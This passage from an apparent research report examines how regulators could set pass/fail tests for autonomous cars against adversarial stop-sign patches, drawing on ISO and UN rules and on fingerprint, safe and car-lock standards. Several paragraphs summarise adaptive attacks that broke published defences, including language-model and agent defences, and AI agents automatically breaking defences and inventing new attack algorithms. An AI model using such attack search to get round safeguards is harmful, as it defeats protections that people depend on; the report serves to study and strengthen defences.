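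*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) suggests adapting another method from ecology, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. The estimator weights each discovery by the inverse of its probability of being sampled, much as importance sampling weights each failure. This requires knowing those probabilities. A fuzzer's designers can at least study how it generates inputs, but nobody can state the probability that a human attacker would have tried a particular patch.

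Even a perfect estimate would apply only to continuing the same search. *STADS* describes its estimates as fairly representative of other campaigns that test the same program for the same time with the same fuzzer and starting inputs. An attacker using a different method has a different probability of discovering something new. The estimates are also harder to apply to perception networks. A network performs nearly the same calculations on every image, so running new code is a poor sign of new behaviour, and testers would have to define a species some other way.

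### Defences that passed their authors' tests

Researchers who publish a defence normally attack it themselves and report that it held. Other researchers have later broken many of these defences with adaptive attacks.

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) summarises the early record for image classifiers. Carlini and Wagner evaded all ten detection methods they examined. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues broke seven of nine defences accepted at one conference. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues examined 13 newer defences and found that all could fail in similar ways. Carlini and colleagues report that, by early 2025, later analysis had shown more than thirty peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective.

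The pattern has continued with language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against texts that make a model break its rules or obey an outsider. Its attacks got past all 12, most with a success rate above 90%, although the original papers had reported rates near zero for most of the defences. In *AutoDojo* (2026), five defences of an AI agent held up well against a fixed list of attacks, but four of them failed against adaptive attacks.

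*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested two simple image defences, which did little better. With either one, the model was right about 40% of the time when the attacker didn't know which defence it used. When the attacker knew, accuracy fell to 8% with one defence and 12% with the other.

These counts don't measure what share of all defences are weak, because researchers choose which defences to attack and probably prefer ones that look breakable. Carlini and colleagues also note that the field rarely treats breaking a single defence as a research contribution, so papers tend to report many breaks at once. Some defences have also survived. Training on attacked images still gives real protection, and *AutoDojo* found that some defences that restrict the whole system protect agents even against its adaptive attacks.

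Still, the record suggests a high starting probability that a new defence has a weakness, and low power for its inventors' own tests. If the starting probability is 90% and the inventors' search has a power of 0.3, meaning a 30% chance of finding a weakness that exists, a failed search lowers the probability only to 86%. A carmaker that adds a defence because its inventors couldn't break it therefore has very little evidence that the defence is robust.

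### The falling cost of search

Breaking a published defence used to take an expert's time. In the first version of *AutoAdvExBench*, from March 2025, running an AI model cost between \$0.51 and \$3.74 per defence, so trying all 51 real implementations would cost less than \$200 even at the highest price. General-purpose coding agents broke none of them, but the best agent built for the task broke 11. Other researchers had already published attacks on some of these defences, although giving the agents the relevant attack paper did not significantly improve their results.

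In the July 2025 version (Carlini, Debenedetti et al., 2025), Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences, compared with 21% for the best model four months earlier. The strongest combination of agents broke 37% of the real defences and 87% of the homework ones. AI models have improved greatly since then, so these percentages probably understate what agents can do now.

AI agents have also begun to invent attack methods. In *Claudini* (2026), agents repeatedly proposed a new attack algorithm for language models, implemented it, tested it and used the result to improve the next one. Their algorithms outperformed more than 30 existing methods. Some also worked on a model the agents had not used during development, which matters to an attacker who can only practise on a substitute for the target model. *Claudini* recommends such automated search as the minimum test for any claim that a defence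 works.

As search gets cheaper, the same budget buys more power. Suppose a certain sum pays for a search of power 0.3 today, and that the chance of success per unit of effort is constant. If the price of that effort falls to a tenth, the same sum pays for the equivalent of ten such searches, with a combined power of 0.97. A car in which the search found no attack in the year of its approval could then be an easy target for an attacker who spends the same amount a few years later. The carmaker can repeat the search at the new price, and has good reason to, because an old failed search becomes weaker evidence about what attackers can afford to find as prices fall.

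Some parts of the search are speeding up more than others. An agent can try thousands of patches on a copy of the network in an afternoon, but someone still has to print the best ones, put them on a sign and test them by driving past in conditions such as rain.

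## What pass/fail rules against attackers exist already?

A search for attacks can serve as an approval test only once someone decides how much effort testers will spend and which results fail the product. Testing bodies have made those decisions for fingerprint readers, safes and car locks. The existing rules for vehicle perception cover how manufacturers manage the risk of attack, but they don't set a numerical minimum for how well the car must resist one.

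### Which standard covers an altered sign?

Carmakers divide their safety work among several standards, most of them from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a broken sensor or a programming error. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers what engineers call functional insufficiencies, such as when nothing is broken but a perception network misreads a sign because its training didn't prepare it for that sign. ISO/SAE 21434 covers cybersecurity.

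A table at the start of ISO 21448 assigns each cause of a hazardous event to one or more standards. A stop sign with an adversarial patch could match four of its lines:

| How one might describe the patch | Matching line in the table | Main standard |
|---|---|---|
| The network misreads the sign | Functional insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms | ISO 21448 |
| The sign is part of the roadside | Impact from vehicle surroundings, including passive infrastructure | ISO 21448 |
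| Someone on the road did something foreseeable | Reasonably foreseeable misuse by the user or other road participants | ISO 21448 |
| Someone attacked the car | Attack exploiting vehicle security vulnerabilities | ISO/SAE 21434 |

ISO 21448 suits weaknesses in perception, but not attackers who exploit them. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm, 2026) describes how engineers at such a company would apply the standard. They choose an acceptance criterion based on a general principle, for example that the new system's benefits must outweigh any new risks. They then break the criterion down into targets for each class of scenario, and use tests to show with a stated statistical confidence that the targets are met. This works for wet roads, but a target expressed as a rate for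 altered stop signs requires an estimate of how often cars will encounter them, which depends on what the attacker decides to do.

ISO/SAE 21434 covers deliberate attackers, but it does not obviously cover someone who puts a patch on a sign, because that person breaks into nothing, sends the car no data and never touches it. It is open to interpretation whether a network's tendency to misread certain patterns is a "vehicle security vulnerability". A note in ISO 21448 excludes "intentional alterations made to the system's operation" from foreseeable misuse. A patch alters the sign, not the system, so the exclusion may not apply, but a manufacturer could argue that it does. Companies can analyse the patch under both standards, but a careless one can leave it out of both analyses by claiming each time that it belongs in the other.

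### Scoring the attacker's effort

Under ISO/SAE 21434, engineers list possible attacks, rate the impact and feasibility of each, and combine the two ratings into a risk value from 1 to 5. The standard offers several ways to rate feasibility. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems* (ud din and Ahmed, 2026) uses the one that scores the effort an attack takes under five headings. A low total means the attack is easy, so its feasibility is high.

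The table below applies this method to an adversarial poster. The scores are illustrative but use the scale in ud din and Ahmed's examples, where a month's work scores 4, an expert 6 and confidential design data 7.

| Kind of effort | Designing a poster for one car model | Printing a published design |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 4 (up to a month) | 0 (a day) |
| Expertise | 6 (expert) | 0 (none) |
| Knowledge of the car | 0 (public) | 0 (public) |
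| Window of opportunity | 4 (moderate) | 4 (moderate) |
| Equipment | 0 (standard) | 0 (standard) |
| **Total** | **14: medium feasibility** | **4: high feasibility** |

If the impact is severe, the risk value is 4 for an attacker who designs the attack and 5 for one who prints a published design. The same car's risk value therefore rises when someone publishes the design, so an assessment made before approval can be out of date a day later. The scores also leave room for judgement. For example, Pavlitska and colleagues gave a sticker on a vehicle only a medium feasibility.

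These headings resemble a test team's search budget, but engineers estimate the effort and look up the score without having to carry out a search. The total leaves out the attack success rate, so a poster that works on one car in 100 can get the same rating as one that works on nearly all of them. For attacks on a car's internal network, ud din and Ahmed found a similar problem. Five attacks had the maximum risk value of 5, although the most sensitive alarm went off for only 2.4% of the data samples in one attack and for 66% to 100% in the other four.

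The risk value isn't a pass mark either. The manufacturer decides whether to remove, reduce, share or accept each risk, and documents the decision.

### Standards for AI components

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds requirements for AI components, which Abbaspour and colleagues summarise as a cycle. Developers derive safety requirements for the AI system, trace each one to requirements for the training data, and analyse how the system could fail. They then test the AI system alone and inside the larger system, and monitor it in use. If they modify it, they must approve it again before release.

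Abbaspour and colleagues also give the example of a module that checks whether a car is still inside its operational design domain. They require it to lose less than 1% of its accuracy when GPS positions are off by five metres, the camera image is noisy or there is light to moderate rain. They chose these limits themselves, and all the disturbances are accidental. A carmaker could write a similar requirement for printed patches, but would have to choose the limit and decide how much effort to put into the test.

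The closest thing to a worst-case criterion is a proposal that predates ISO/PAS 8800. In *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility*, Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues (2023), from the car-parts supplier ZF, Germany's federal cybersecurity agency and a German testing company, argue that existing rules do not consider the particular weaknesses of AI. They propose 50 requirements, one of which requires performance to stay within "the allowed worst-case error", whether the cause is bad weather or an adversarial attack. They strongly recommend this requirement at all four of the car industry's safety levels and consider it highly testable. But someone still has to set the allowed error for each use, and they rate the work of making the requirement concrete as "major".

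### Approval under the UN regulations

Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. UN vehicle regulations are binding in the countries that apply them, and an authority there can refuse to approve a vehicle that doesn't comply.

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), which covers cybersecurity, contains a pass/fail rule. UNECE, the UN's economic commission for Europe, hosts the forum that writes vehicle regulations. According to the *UN ECE R155 Executive Summary*, the authority must refuse approval if the manufacturer's risk assessment is not exhaustive or if the vehicle lacks protection against the risks that the assessment identified. Tests must check that the documented protections work, especially against high risks. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, from Britain's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, notes that the regulation's requirements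 correspond closely to ISO/SAE 21434.

Under Regulation 155, a manufacturer that lists adversarial patches as a risk has to protect the car against them and show that the protection works. A manufacturer that lists few risks may therefore have less to prove than one that looked for attacks more thoroughly, unless the approval authority notices the omissions. The regulation doesn't specify how many patches testers should try, how long they should spend designing them or how often a patch may succeed. Alagarswamy and colleagues name it among the rules that do not consider AI-related aspects.

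UN Regulation 185 covers automated driving systems that perform the entire driving task within their design domain, including those that may ask a human to take over. The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) adopted it on 24 June 2026, together with a parallel Global Technical Regulation for countries with different approval systems. The two texts share a technical foundation, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The Global Technical Regulation isn't binding by itself, and each country decides whether to put it into national law.

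As of early December 2026, Regulation 185 is not yet in force. In a legal notice on 30 July, the United Nations (2026) informed the countries in the agreement that they had six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation enters into force at the end of that period, around 30 January 2027. Other sources differ on the timing. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, UN News (2026) expected the regulation to enter into force about a month after the vote, and Connected Automated Driving (2026) repeated this in July in *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*. A day earlier, Gardner (2026) wrote in *UN automated driving regulation* that the timing was not yet confirmed.

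Under the regulation, the manufacturer must run an audited safety management system throughout the vehicle's life. It must also submit a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-based argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk and is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads. After approval, the manufacturer must monitor the vehicles and report significant safety events. Inside Global Tech adds that the system must include cybersecurity capabilities, and that authorities will check whether the manufacturer's scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions.

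None of these rules sets a numerical threshold for resistance to attack. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft Global Technical Regulation, found no objective, quantitative performance requirements in the draft. Its requirements are qualitative, such as that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". The EU's indicative limit of $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour covers accidents, not attacks.

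A person would normally read a stop sign correctly despite a small adversarial patch, so a car that misses the sign is doing worse than a careful human driver. However, almost every perception network may be vulnerable to some such patch, and the comparison with a human driver does not determine how easy the patch must be to find before the risk becomes unreasonable.

Rules for reporting incidents after approval may also treat attacks on signs differently from other attacks. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a proposal to define reportable cybersecurity incidents in terms of threats to the car's safety-relevant electronic control units. A poster beside the road doesn't tamper with any control unit. If it caused a crash, the manufacturer would have to report a safety event, but under this definition it might not have to report an attack.

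### Why regulators chose a safety case

The lack of limits was deliberate. At the WP.29 session in March 2026, Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, said the rules rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring in service "than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria". The session report is in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026).

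This makes sense because the rules have to cover both a car that drives itself only on motorways and a robotaxi in a crowded city, and one set of tests would suit neither well. They also have to work both in Europe, where authorities approve a vehicle before its sale, and in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Sidley points out that a flexible safety case can fit both systems. Gardner adds that no single validation method is enough for the new kinds of safety problem that automated driving creates, and that rules based on outcomes can develop with the technology.

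A fixed test would be an especially poor measure of robustness against attackers. If a regulation listed 50 patches, manufacturers would train their networks on those 50, and an attacker would design a different one. A pass could be as misleading as the good results against the fixed list in *AutoDojo*.

In comments to the US road safety agency NHTSA, the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026) supports the safety case but considers the comparison with a human driver insufficient without objective criteria for measuring it. It warns that without independent evaluation of the claims, a safety case could become "a documentation exercise" in which the manufacturer alone decides whether its car is safe enough. This criticism applies less to Europe, where an authority reviews the case, but the reviewer still needs some basis for deciding whether a month of searching for adversarial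 patches was enough.

Guidance on the evidence manufacturers should provide may add more detail, but GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists it as a draft, which WP.29 may adopt in March 2027. China has written a national regulation based on the global draft and, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), added more detailed provisions. A proposal from the Netherlands, dated 22 October 2026 and summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), would instead regulate AI in vehicles through companies' internal processes and so avoid the need for product-specific AI tests.

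A regulator can set a pass/fail limit without fixing the list of attacks. Tests of fingerprint readers, for example, fix the limit and how it is measured, but leave the tester some freedom in making the attacks.

### Judging a fingerprint reader by the worst fake

A fingerprint reader might confuse two random people less than once in 10,000 comparisons and still accept a silicone copy of its owner's finger. Tests that use only strangers' real fingers won't reveal this weakness, however many people take part.

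ISO/IEC 30107-3, first published in 2017 and revised in 2023, describes how to test with fakes. It groups them into species, where a species is all the fakes made by one method, such as gelatine fingers cast from a mould. If the tester presents fakes of species $s$ a total of $N_s$ times and the detector takes $k_s$ of them for genuine, the error rate for that species is $k_s/N_s$. The result for a group of species that take similar effort is the rate for the worst one:

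$$\max_s \frac{k_s}{N_s}.$$

Suppose a detector accepts 1% of the fakes from each of 13 species and 40% from the fourteenth. The average rate is under 4%, which looks good, but a thief would use the fourteenth. Taking the maximum instead gives 40%.

The standard has no pass mark, so certification programmes add their own. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that promotes sign-in without passwords, started one in 2018. Its original requirements show how a test can combine a limit for ordinary use with a limit for attacks:

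- **Ordinary use.** The rate at which the product accepted the wrong person had to be below 1 in 10,000, measured at the upper end of an 80% confidence interval. The test needed at least 245 people. They form 29,890 different pairs, and by the rule of three, no false match among that many independent comparisons gives a 95% upper limit of almost exactly 1 in 10,000.
- **Attacks.** The laboratory tried 14 species of fake, six simple ones and eight that took more skill. The product had to accept fewer than 20% of the attempts with each species.

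FIDO has since revised its requirements, so these figures illustrate the method and are not its current limits. Google's compatibility rules for Android phones have a similar structure. In recent versions, a fingerprint or face lock in the strongest class may accept at most 7% of simple fakes and 20% of harder ones. Before counting successes, Android's testers adjust how they present each fake until they find what works best against that phone. The tests of patches on production cars omitted this step.

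Repeated attempts, like video frames, may not be independent. Suppose a laboratory copies one finger from each of 15 people and presents each fake to a fingerprint reader ten times. If the reader rejects all 150 attempts, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 2% on the attack success rate for that species. But some people's fingers may be easier to copy than others. If attempts with the same finger have a correlation of 0.1, the 150 attempts give only as much information as about 79 independent ones, and the limit rises to nearly 4%.

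A pass certifies that particular kinds of fake, made by a competent laboratory with a certain amount of effort, succeed less often than the limit. It provides no evidence about kinds of fake that the laboratory didn't try. When someone invents a new kind, the programme can add it to later tests, but certificates already issued cover only the kinds tested at the time.

The percentages allowed for phones would be far too high for cars. A phone typically asks for a PIN after a few failed attempts. At 7% per attempt, a thief with five independent tries has about a 30% chance of getting in, and success unlocks only one phone. A roadside poster can affect every passing car, so at 7% it would fool about 70 cars in 1,000. Rejecting a doubtful input is also safer for a phone, whose owner can type the PIN, than for a car approaching a real stop sign.

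The idea of a species is also harder to apply to patches. Gelatine fingers from similar moulds should perform alike, so a sample of them is a fair guide to the rest. But patches printed on the same paper can differ greatly in effect, depending on how well someone optimised the pattern. A species of patch would have to include the design method and the effort spent on it, as well as the material.

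### Working minutes

UL 687, an American standard, rates burglary-resistant safes by how long they resist attack. To earn a TL-15 rating, a safe must withstand 15 minutes of attack with hand tools, picking tools, portable electric tools, carbide drills and pressure devices. The TL-30 rating requires 30 minutes and adds abrasive cutting wheels and power saws. A safe fails if, within the rated time, the testers open the door or cut a six-square-inch hole through the door or front face.

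Only working time counts, so the clock stops while the testers change tools or rest. They can study the manufacturer's drawings before they start, so the safe's rating can't depend on its design being secret.

The rating certifies that skilled people with the listed tools did not get through the tested surfaces within the rated time, not that the safe is burglar-proof. TL-15 and TL-30 cover only the door and the front, so they don't measure resistance to a burglar who cuts through the back. Other ratings cover all six sides or add cutting torches. When burglars start using a better tool, the standards body can add it to a list or create a new rating, but existing safes keep their old ratings, which don't account for that tool.

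Minutes are a useful measure for safes because a burglar has to repeat the work on every safe and risks setting off an alarm that brings the police each time. An adversarial poster may take an expert weeks to design, but each copy then takes minutes to print and put up. UL 687 doesn't count preparation time, which is nearly all of the effort for a poster. A test for vehicle perception that copied the safe standard directly would measure only the time it takes to put the poster up.

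Tests of resistance to car theft also use minimum times. Thatcham Research, a British centre funded by insurers, has traditionally expected a car to resist entry for two minutes and being driven away for five. These tests correctly measured resistance to older attacks, but thieves then began using radio equipment to relay the signal from a key inside the owner's house, so that the car unlocked and started normally however strong its locks were. When Thatcham began including keyless systems in its published security ratings in 2019, it rated six of the first 11 cars "poor" because of this weakness.

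UN Regulation 116, which covers protection of vehicles against unauthorised use, sets numerical limits on an attacker's search. An electronic key must have at least 50,000 possible codes. It must also either change its code with each use or ensure that trying every code takes at least ten days, for example by allowing no more than 5,000 attempts a day. If the full search takes exactly ten days, every code is equally likely and the thief never repeats one, the thief's chance of having found the code is 10% after one day, 50% after five and 100% after ten.

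This calculation works because the designer knows how many codes exist and that only one of them opens the car. Nobody knows how many printable patches would fool a perception network. An attacker can also improve a patch that almost works, whereas a wrong key code gives a thief no hint about the right one.

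## Can a search budget and a failure-rate limit form one coherent requirement?

The standard for safes sets how hard testers must try, and the fingerprint rules limit how often the most successful fake may work. A single requirement for vehicle perception can do both if the limit applies to the strongest attack the testers found rather than to attacks in general.

Alagarswamy and colleagues tried a simple version. Their own rule required a network that classifies German traffic signs to stay within an allowed worst-case error, with an example pass mark of more than 90% of signs classified correctly. The network failed both tests, classifying about 79% of 2,580 images correctly in simulated heavy rain and about 21% under a digital attack.

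Those scores clearly fall short of 90%, but a closer result would have been harder to judge. The example sets no confidence level, so a score of 90.5% would pass even though the true accuracy could be as low as 89.5%. It limits the size of the attacker's changes but not the effort spent finding them, so an attack that searched less would have made the same network look better. It also scores each image separately, whereas a car acts on many images of each sign. Alagarswamy and colleagues chose the numbers only to show how an audit could work, and they consider physical attacks a larger threat than digital ones.

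### Six things to fix in advance

A fuller requirement for stop signs and printed patches might read as follows. The numbers are illustrative.

1. The attack is one printed patch, no larger than 30 by 30 centimetres, on a stop sign. Four engineers have 30 working days to design it, with a printer, a fixed amount of computing and a car of the same model.
2. The attack succeeds if the car enters the junction without stopping. Missing the sign in some frames doesn't count if the car still stops. One trial is one whole approach.
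3. At the end of the search, the engineers hand over the strongest patch they have found and can no longer change it.
4. Other testers draw a fresh set of junctions, times of day and weather conditions that the engineers have not used.
5. In those scenes, the patch must succeed less often than a limit $q$, and the test must show this with a stated confidence.
6. The pass lapses on a fixed date, or earlier if the manufacturer changes the software or cameras, the car starts operating in a new kind of place, or someone publishes a better patch.

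The rule has to cover the test scenes because they can determine the result. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) describes a simulated car approaching an altered stop sign in severe sun glare, where small changes in the sun's height strongly affected perception. A manufacturer that could choose the time of day for the test could therefore influence the result.

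Suppose the car passes with $q = 5\%$ at 95% confidence. The evidence then supports this sentence:

> Four engineers with this equipment and access spent 30 working days looking for a printed patch that makes this car, with this software, drive past a stop sign. With 95% confidence, the patch they submitted succeeds in less than 5% of approaches in the conditions the test sampled.

It does not support this one:

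> With 95% confidence, printed patches make this car drive past a stop sign in less than 5% of approaches.

The second sentence covers every patch, including one that another team might design next week. A pass is stronger evidence about such patches when the engineers are more likely to find weaknesses that exist, and an evaluator can estimate that likelihood by planting weaknesses for them to find.

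The first sentence also does not require predicting how often people will attack, because the 5% is a share of encounters with the patch.

### 59 clean approaches, or at most four failures in 181

Collins (2010), in *Binomial Distribution*, a guide for statisticians at the US Army Research Laboratory, gives the rule for choosing the number of trials. If the test allows at most $k$ successful attacks, the right number is the smallest $n$ for which a patch with a true success rate of $q$ would pass no more than 5% of the time:

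$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}\,q^i(1-q)^{n-i} \le 0.05.$$

With $q = 5\%$ and no successes allowed, this becomes $0.95^n \le 0.05$, which gives 59 approaches. If the test allows four successes, it needs 181.

The 5% limit on the patch's success rate is easy to confuse with the 5% risk of passing a car that doesn't meet that limit. Collins's own summary contains this mistake, giving 29 clean trials as enough to show 95% reliability with 90% confidence. A later calculation in the guide confirms that 29 clean trials show 90% reliability with 95% confidence. Showing 95% reliability with 90% confidence takes 45 clean trials.

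Both tests are equally hard to pass for a car at the limit, but a good car is much more likely to pass the 181-approach test than the 59-approach test. If the patch's true success rate is 1%, a fifth of the limit, the car passes the 59-approach test with probability $0.99^{59}$, or 55%, and the 181-approach test with probability 96%. The table also shows the chance of passing five such tests, one for each of five attack classes, if their results are independent.

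| Successful attacks allowed | Approaches needed | Chance of passing one class at a true rate of 1% | Chance of passing all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% | 5% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% | 26% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% | 50% |
| 4 | 181 | 96% | 83% |
| 6 | 234 | 99% | 95% |

The shortest test saves less testing than it appears to, because it rejects nearly half of the cars that are five times better than required, and their manufacturers will ask to be tested again. Singh points out that an assessor who never approves anything causes no harm after approval, so tests have to be compared at the same pass rate for systems that meet the requirement.

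A car whose true failure rate is close to the limit takes many trials to judge, because the number of trials grows with the inverse square of the gap between the two. A car with a true rate of 4% would need about 4,600 approaches for a 95% chance of passing. In one of Singh's robot experiments, where the reference failure rate was 45%, excluding a rate one percentage point higher would have taken about 23,000 trials on average, but the plan allowed 40. To pass a short test, a manufacturer therefore has to build a car with a failure rate well below the limit.

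### Why five classes need no correction

Researchers who run several statistical tests usually have to make each one stricter, because every extra test is another chance to be wrong. This requirement doesn't need that correction, because the car has to pass in *every* class.

Suppose the five classes are printed patches, false-sign posters, projected light, camera blur and lidar interference, and the submitted poster works in at least 5% of encounters. The regulator can approve the car by mistake only if the car passes the poster test, which happens at most 5% of the time. The other four tests only give the car more chances to fail. The risk of false approval is therefore at most 5%, even if the results of the five tests are correlated.

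If passing in any one class were enough for approval, a car at the failure-rate limit in all five would have about a 23% chance of passing at least one by luck. Repeating the same test also makes a lucky pass more likely. A car at the limit passes the 59-approach test 4.8% of the time, so a manufacturer that enters the same unchanged car ten times has a 39% chance of at least one pass.

A regulator can prevent this by halving the allowed risk with each attempt, starting at 2.5%, so that the total never exceeds 5%. The first attempt then requires 72 clean approaches and the second 86. The manufacturer can also change the car and start again with a new search, but the regulator has to check that more than the version number has changed.

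This protection against false approval also makes good cars more likely to fail, because each additional class is another chance to fail by bad luck. A car with a true failure rate of 1% in every class passes all five of the short tests only 5% of the time. Using 234 approaches per class, or 1,170 in total, raises this to 95%. Lowering the standard of proof in each class would also help good cars pass, but it would make a car with one serious weakness more likely to pass too.

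### Why the patch needs fresh scenes

The engineers try many patches and keep the one with the best score, but that score partly reflects luck. Suppose they test 200 patches in 20 scenes each, and every patch has a true success rate of 5%. On average, a patch succeeds once. But there is a 96% chance that at least one of the 200 succeeds four times or more, an observed rate of at least 20%. A regulator who judged the car by that score would overestimate the patch's success rate, which would still be 5% in new scenes.

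A patch may also work only in the scenes used to design it, for example because it depends on the shadow that falls on one particular sign. Alagarswamy and colleagues require a network to be evaluated on different recordings from those used to train it, such as recordings of another scene or in other weather. The patch test must similarly use new junctions, not later frames from a junction the engineers have already used.

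The engineers can also miss a strong patch by chance. Suppose one of the 200 patches has a true success rate of 15% and the rest have 5%. The strong patch has only a 17% chance of succeeding in five or more of 20 scenes, while at least one of the others will almost certainly succeed in four or more. So the engineers could easily submit the wrong patch. They would do better to retest every patch that succeeded at least twice, or about 53 of the 200. The strong patch has an 82% chance of being among them, and testing each in another 100 scenes would usually identify it. This would take over 5,000 more approaches, so most of them would have to be simulated.

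Even if the submitted patch is the best of the 200, a better-adapted search may find a stronger one outside them, as happened with the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke. Let $s$ be the true success rate of the submitted patch and $s^*$ the rate of the best patch in the class. The test can show with 95% confidence that $s < 5\%$, but $s \le s^*$ by definition, so $s$ is only a lower limit on $s^*$. Testing the submitted patch on more fresh scenes cannot give an upper limit on $s^*$.

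### Passing on every distribution in a family

*Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software* (Abebe, Hardt and colleagues, 2022) proposes a similar requirement for criminal trials. It concerns programs that produce evidence, such as those that match a defendant's DNA to a mixed sample. A program could be right about 99% of mixtures and always wrong about the other 1%. Its high average accuracy would not help a defendant whose sample belonged to the 1%.

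They propose that the defence should choose a family $F$ of input distributions that resemble the case, and a check that sets the acceptable performance. A program $A$ passes if

$$\text{check}(A, Q) = \text{Pass} \quad\text{for every } Q \in F.$$

For a sample with DNA from two people, $F$ might contain three distributions of two-person mixtures: those with 100 to 200 picograms of DNA, those analysed on one manufacturer's equipment, and those in which one person contributed two to four times as much DNA as the other. A good result on one distribution can't make up for a bad result on another. If a distribution has too few samples to judge with confidence, the program fails the check for that distribution.

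The vehicle requirement has the same form, with one distribution of encounters for each submitted attack. A regulator could add distributions to the family by testing dusk, rain and sharp bends separately. The rule about small samples would also stop a manufacturer from claiming to have passed in snow after hardly any tests there.

However, Abebe and colleagues reasonably exclude trivial choices such as "a point-mass on a known failure case", meaning a distribution containing only one input, on which the program is known to fail. Almost any program fails on some input, and a family of distributions that is too large or too specific would make all statistical software unusable in court. But an attacker would choose a known failure case, such as the one junction in 20 where a patch always works.

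A regulator can partly solve this by making the location part of the attack. The engineers would submit a patch and a description of where to put it, such as "just after a right-hand bend, facing the evening sun". The testers would draw their fresh scenes only from places that fit the description. To exclude single junctions, the regulator could require the description to fit at least 1% of the junctions where the car operates. The claim would still not cover an attacker who searches a whole city for one exceptional junction, so the published result should state the 1% minimum.

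### Does more search ever help a product pass?

If the engineers submit only one patch, a longer search can make a car more likely to pass, which should never happen. Suppose that after 15 days their best patch has a true success rate of 10% and has succeeded in two of 20 scenes. During the next 15 days, a patch with a true success rate of 2% succeeds in three of 20 scenes by luck, so they submit it instead. The car's chance of passing the 181-approach test rises from almost zero to 70%.

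The engineers can avoid this by submitting every serious candidate and requiring the car to pass against each one. Further search can then only add tests. The drawback, as with additional attack classes, is that each added test gives the car another chance to fail. If ten candidates each have a true failure rate of 1%, the car passes all ten of the 181-approach tests only 69% of the time.

The budget should count working time, as the standard for safes does. Otherwise a manufacturer could weaken the search by delivering the car late or answering questions slowly.

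### Would two laboratories agree?

Two laboratories can disagree even if they test the same patch. In the 181-approach test, if the true failure rate is 1%, one laboratory passes the car and the other fails it about 7% of the time. At 2%, still well below the limit, they disagree 42% of the time. More approaches would reduce the disagreement.

Differences between the searches are harder to remove. If each laboratory has a 60% chance of finding a patch that works on half of all approaches, exactly one will find such a patch 48% of the time. But the two results don't contradict each other, because a search can fail even when a strong patch exists. The laboratory that found the patch can send it to the other to test in its own fresh scenes, and if the patch works there too, the car fails.

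So it matters who chooses the laboratory. A manufacturer that can choose will prefer one that rarely finds weaknesses. The regulator can instead assign laboratories and regularly test them all on the same planted weaknesses.

### Can a manufacturer train for the test?

If the search method is public, a manufacturer can run it in-house and keep training the network until the method no longer finds failures. This training may remove real weaknesses, but it may also only make the method ineffective, as gradient masking does, and leave the car just as vulnerable to a different search.

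The regulator should publish the attack classes, search budget, definition of failure and failure-rate limit, but let the test engineers choose their own methods and change them once they have studied the car. A manufacturer could easily cheat if it knew which 50 printed patches the engineers would use, but not if it knew only that four people would spend 30 days on such patches. The test scenes also have to be new for each attempt, because a manufacturer that has seen them can train its perception system on them.

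### Who sets the budget?

A manufacturer that sets its own search budget has a reason to make it small. The DNA programs show how closely developers can be involved in testing their own products. Abebe and colleagues cite a list of eight validation studies of one program, TrueAllele. The chief executive of the company that makes it co-authored seven and was thanked for guidance in the eighth. Abebe and colleagues think even neutral oversight bodies are not ideally placed for hostile testing, and want technical experts to work in public defenders' offices, where finding faults in the evidence is already part of the job. For cars, a regulator could pay a laboratory a bonus for each successful attack.

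The search budget should match the effort an attacker would consider worthwhile. One poster design may work on every car of a model, so weeks of expert time are a realistic minimum. Setting the limit $q$ also requires judgement. If 1,000 cars pass a poster in a day, a true success rate just under 5% means almost 50 failures a day. Lowering $q$ to 0.1% would reduce this to about one, but demonstrating that the system meets this limit would take 2,995 approaches without a failure. Testers can calculate how many approaches they need once $q is set, but the choice of $q$ depends on how much harm the public will accept.

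As search gets cheaper, it matters whether the budget is set in money or in amount of search. If the rule fixes a sum of money, testers can buy more search every year, so the test keeps up with what attackers can afford. But a car approved this year will have passed an easier test than one approved in three years under the same rule. If the rule instead fixes the number of queries or the amount of computing, results from different years are easier to compare, but the test becomes weaker relative to real attackers. A fixed sum of money protects the public better, as long as the certificate records how much search the money bought and expires after a year or two.

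### Scoring the difficulty instead

The requirement fixes the attacker's budget and measures the damage. One can also fix the damage and measure the budget the attacker needs. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) makes this distinction for networks that label every pixel of an image, and notes that researchers take the second approach less often. In that paper, "budget" means the size of the change to the image, but the distinction also applies to search effort.

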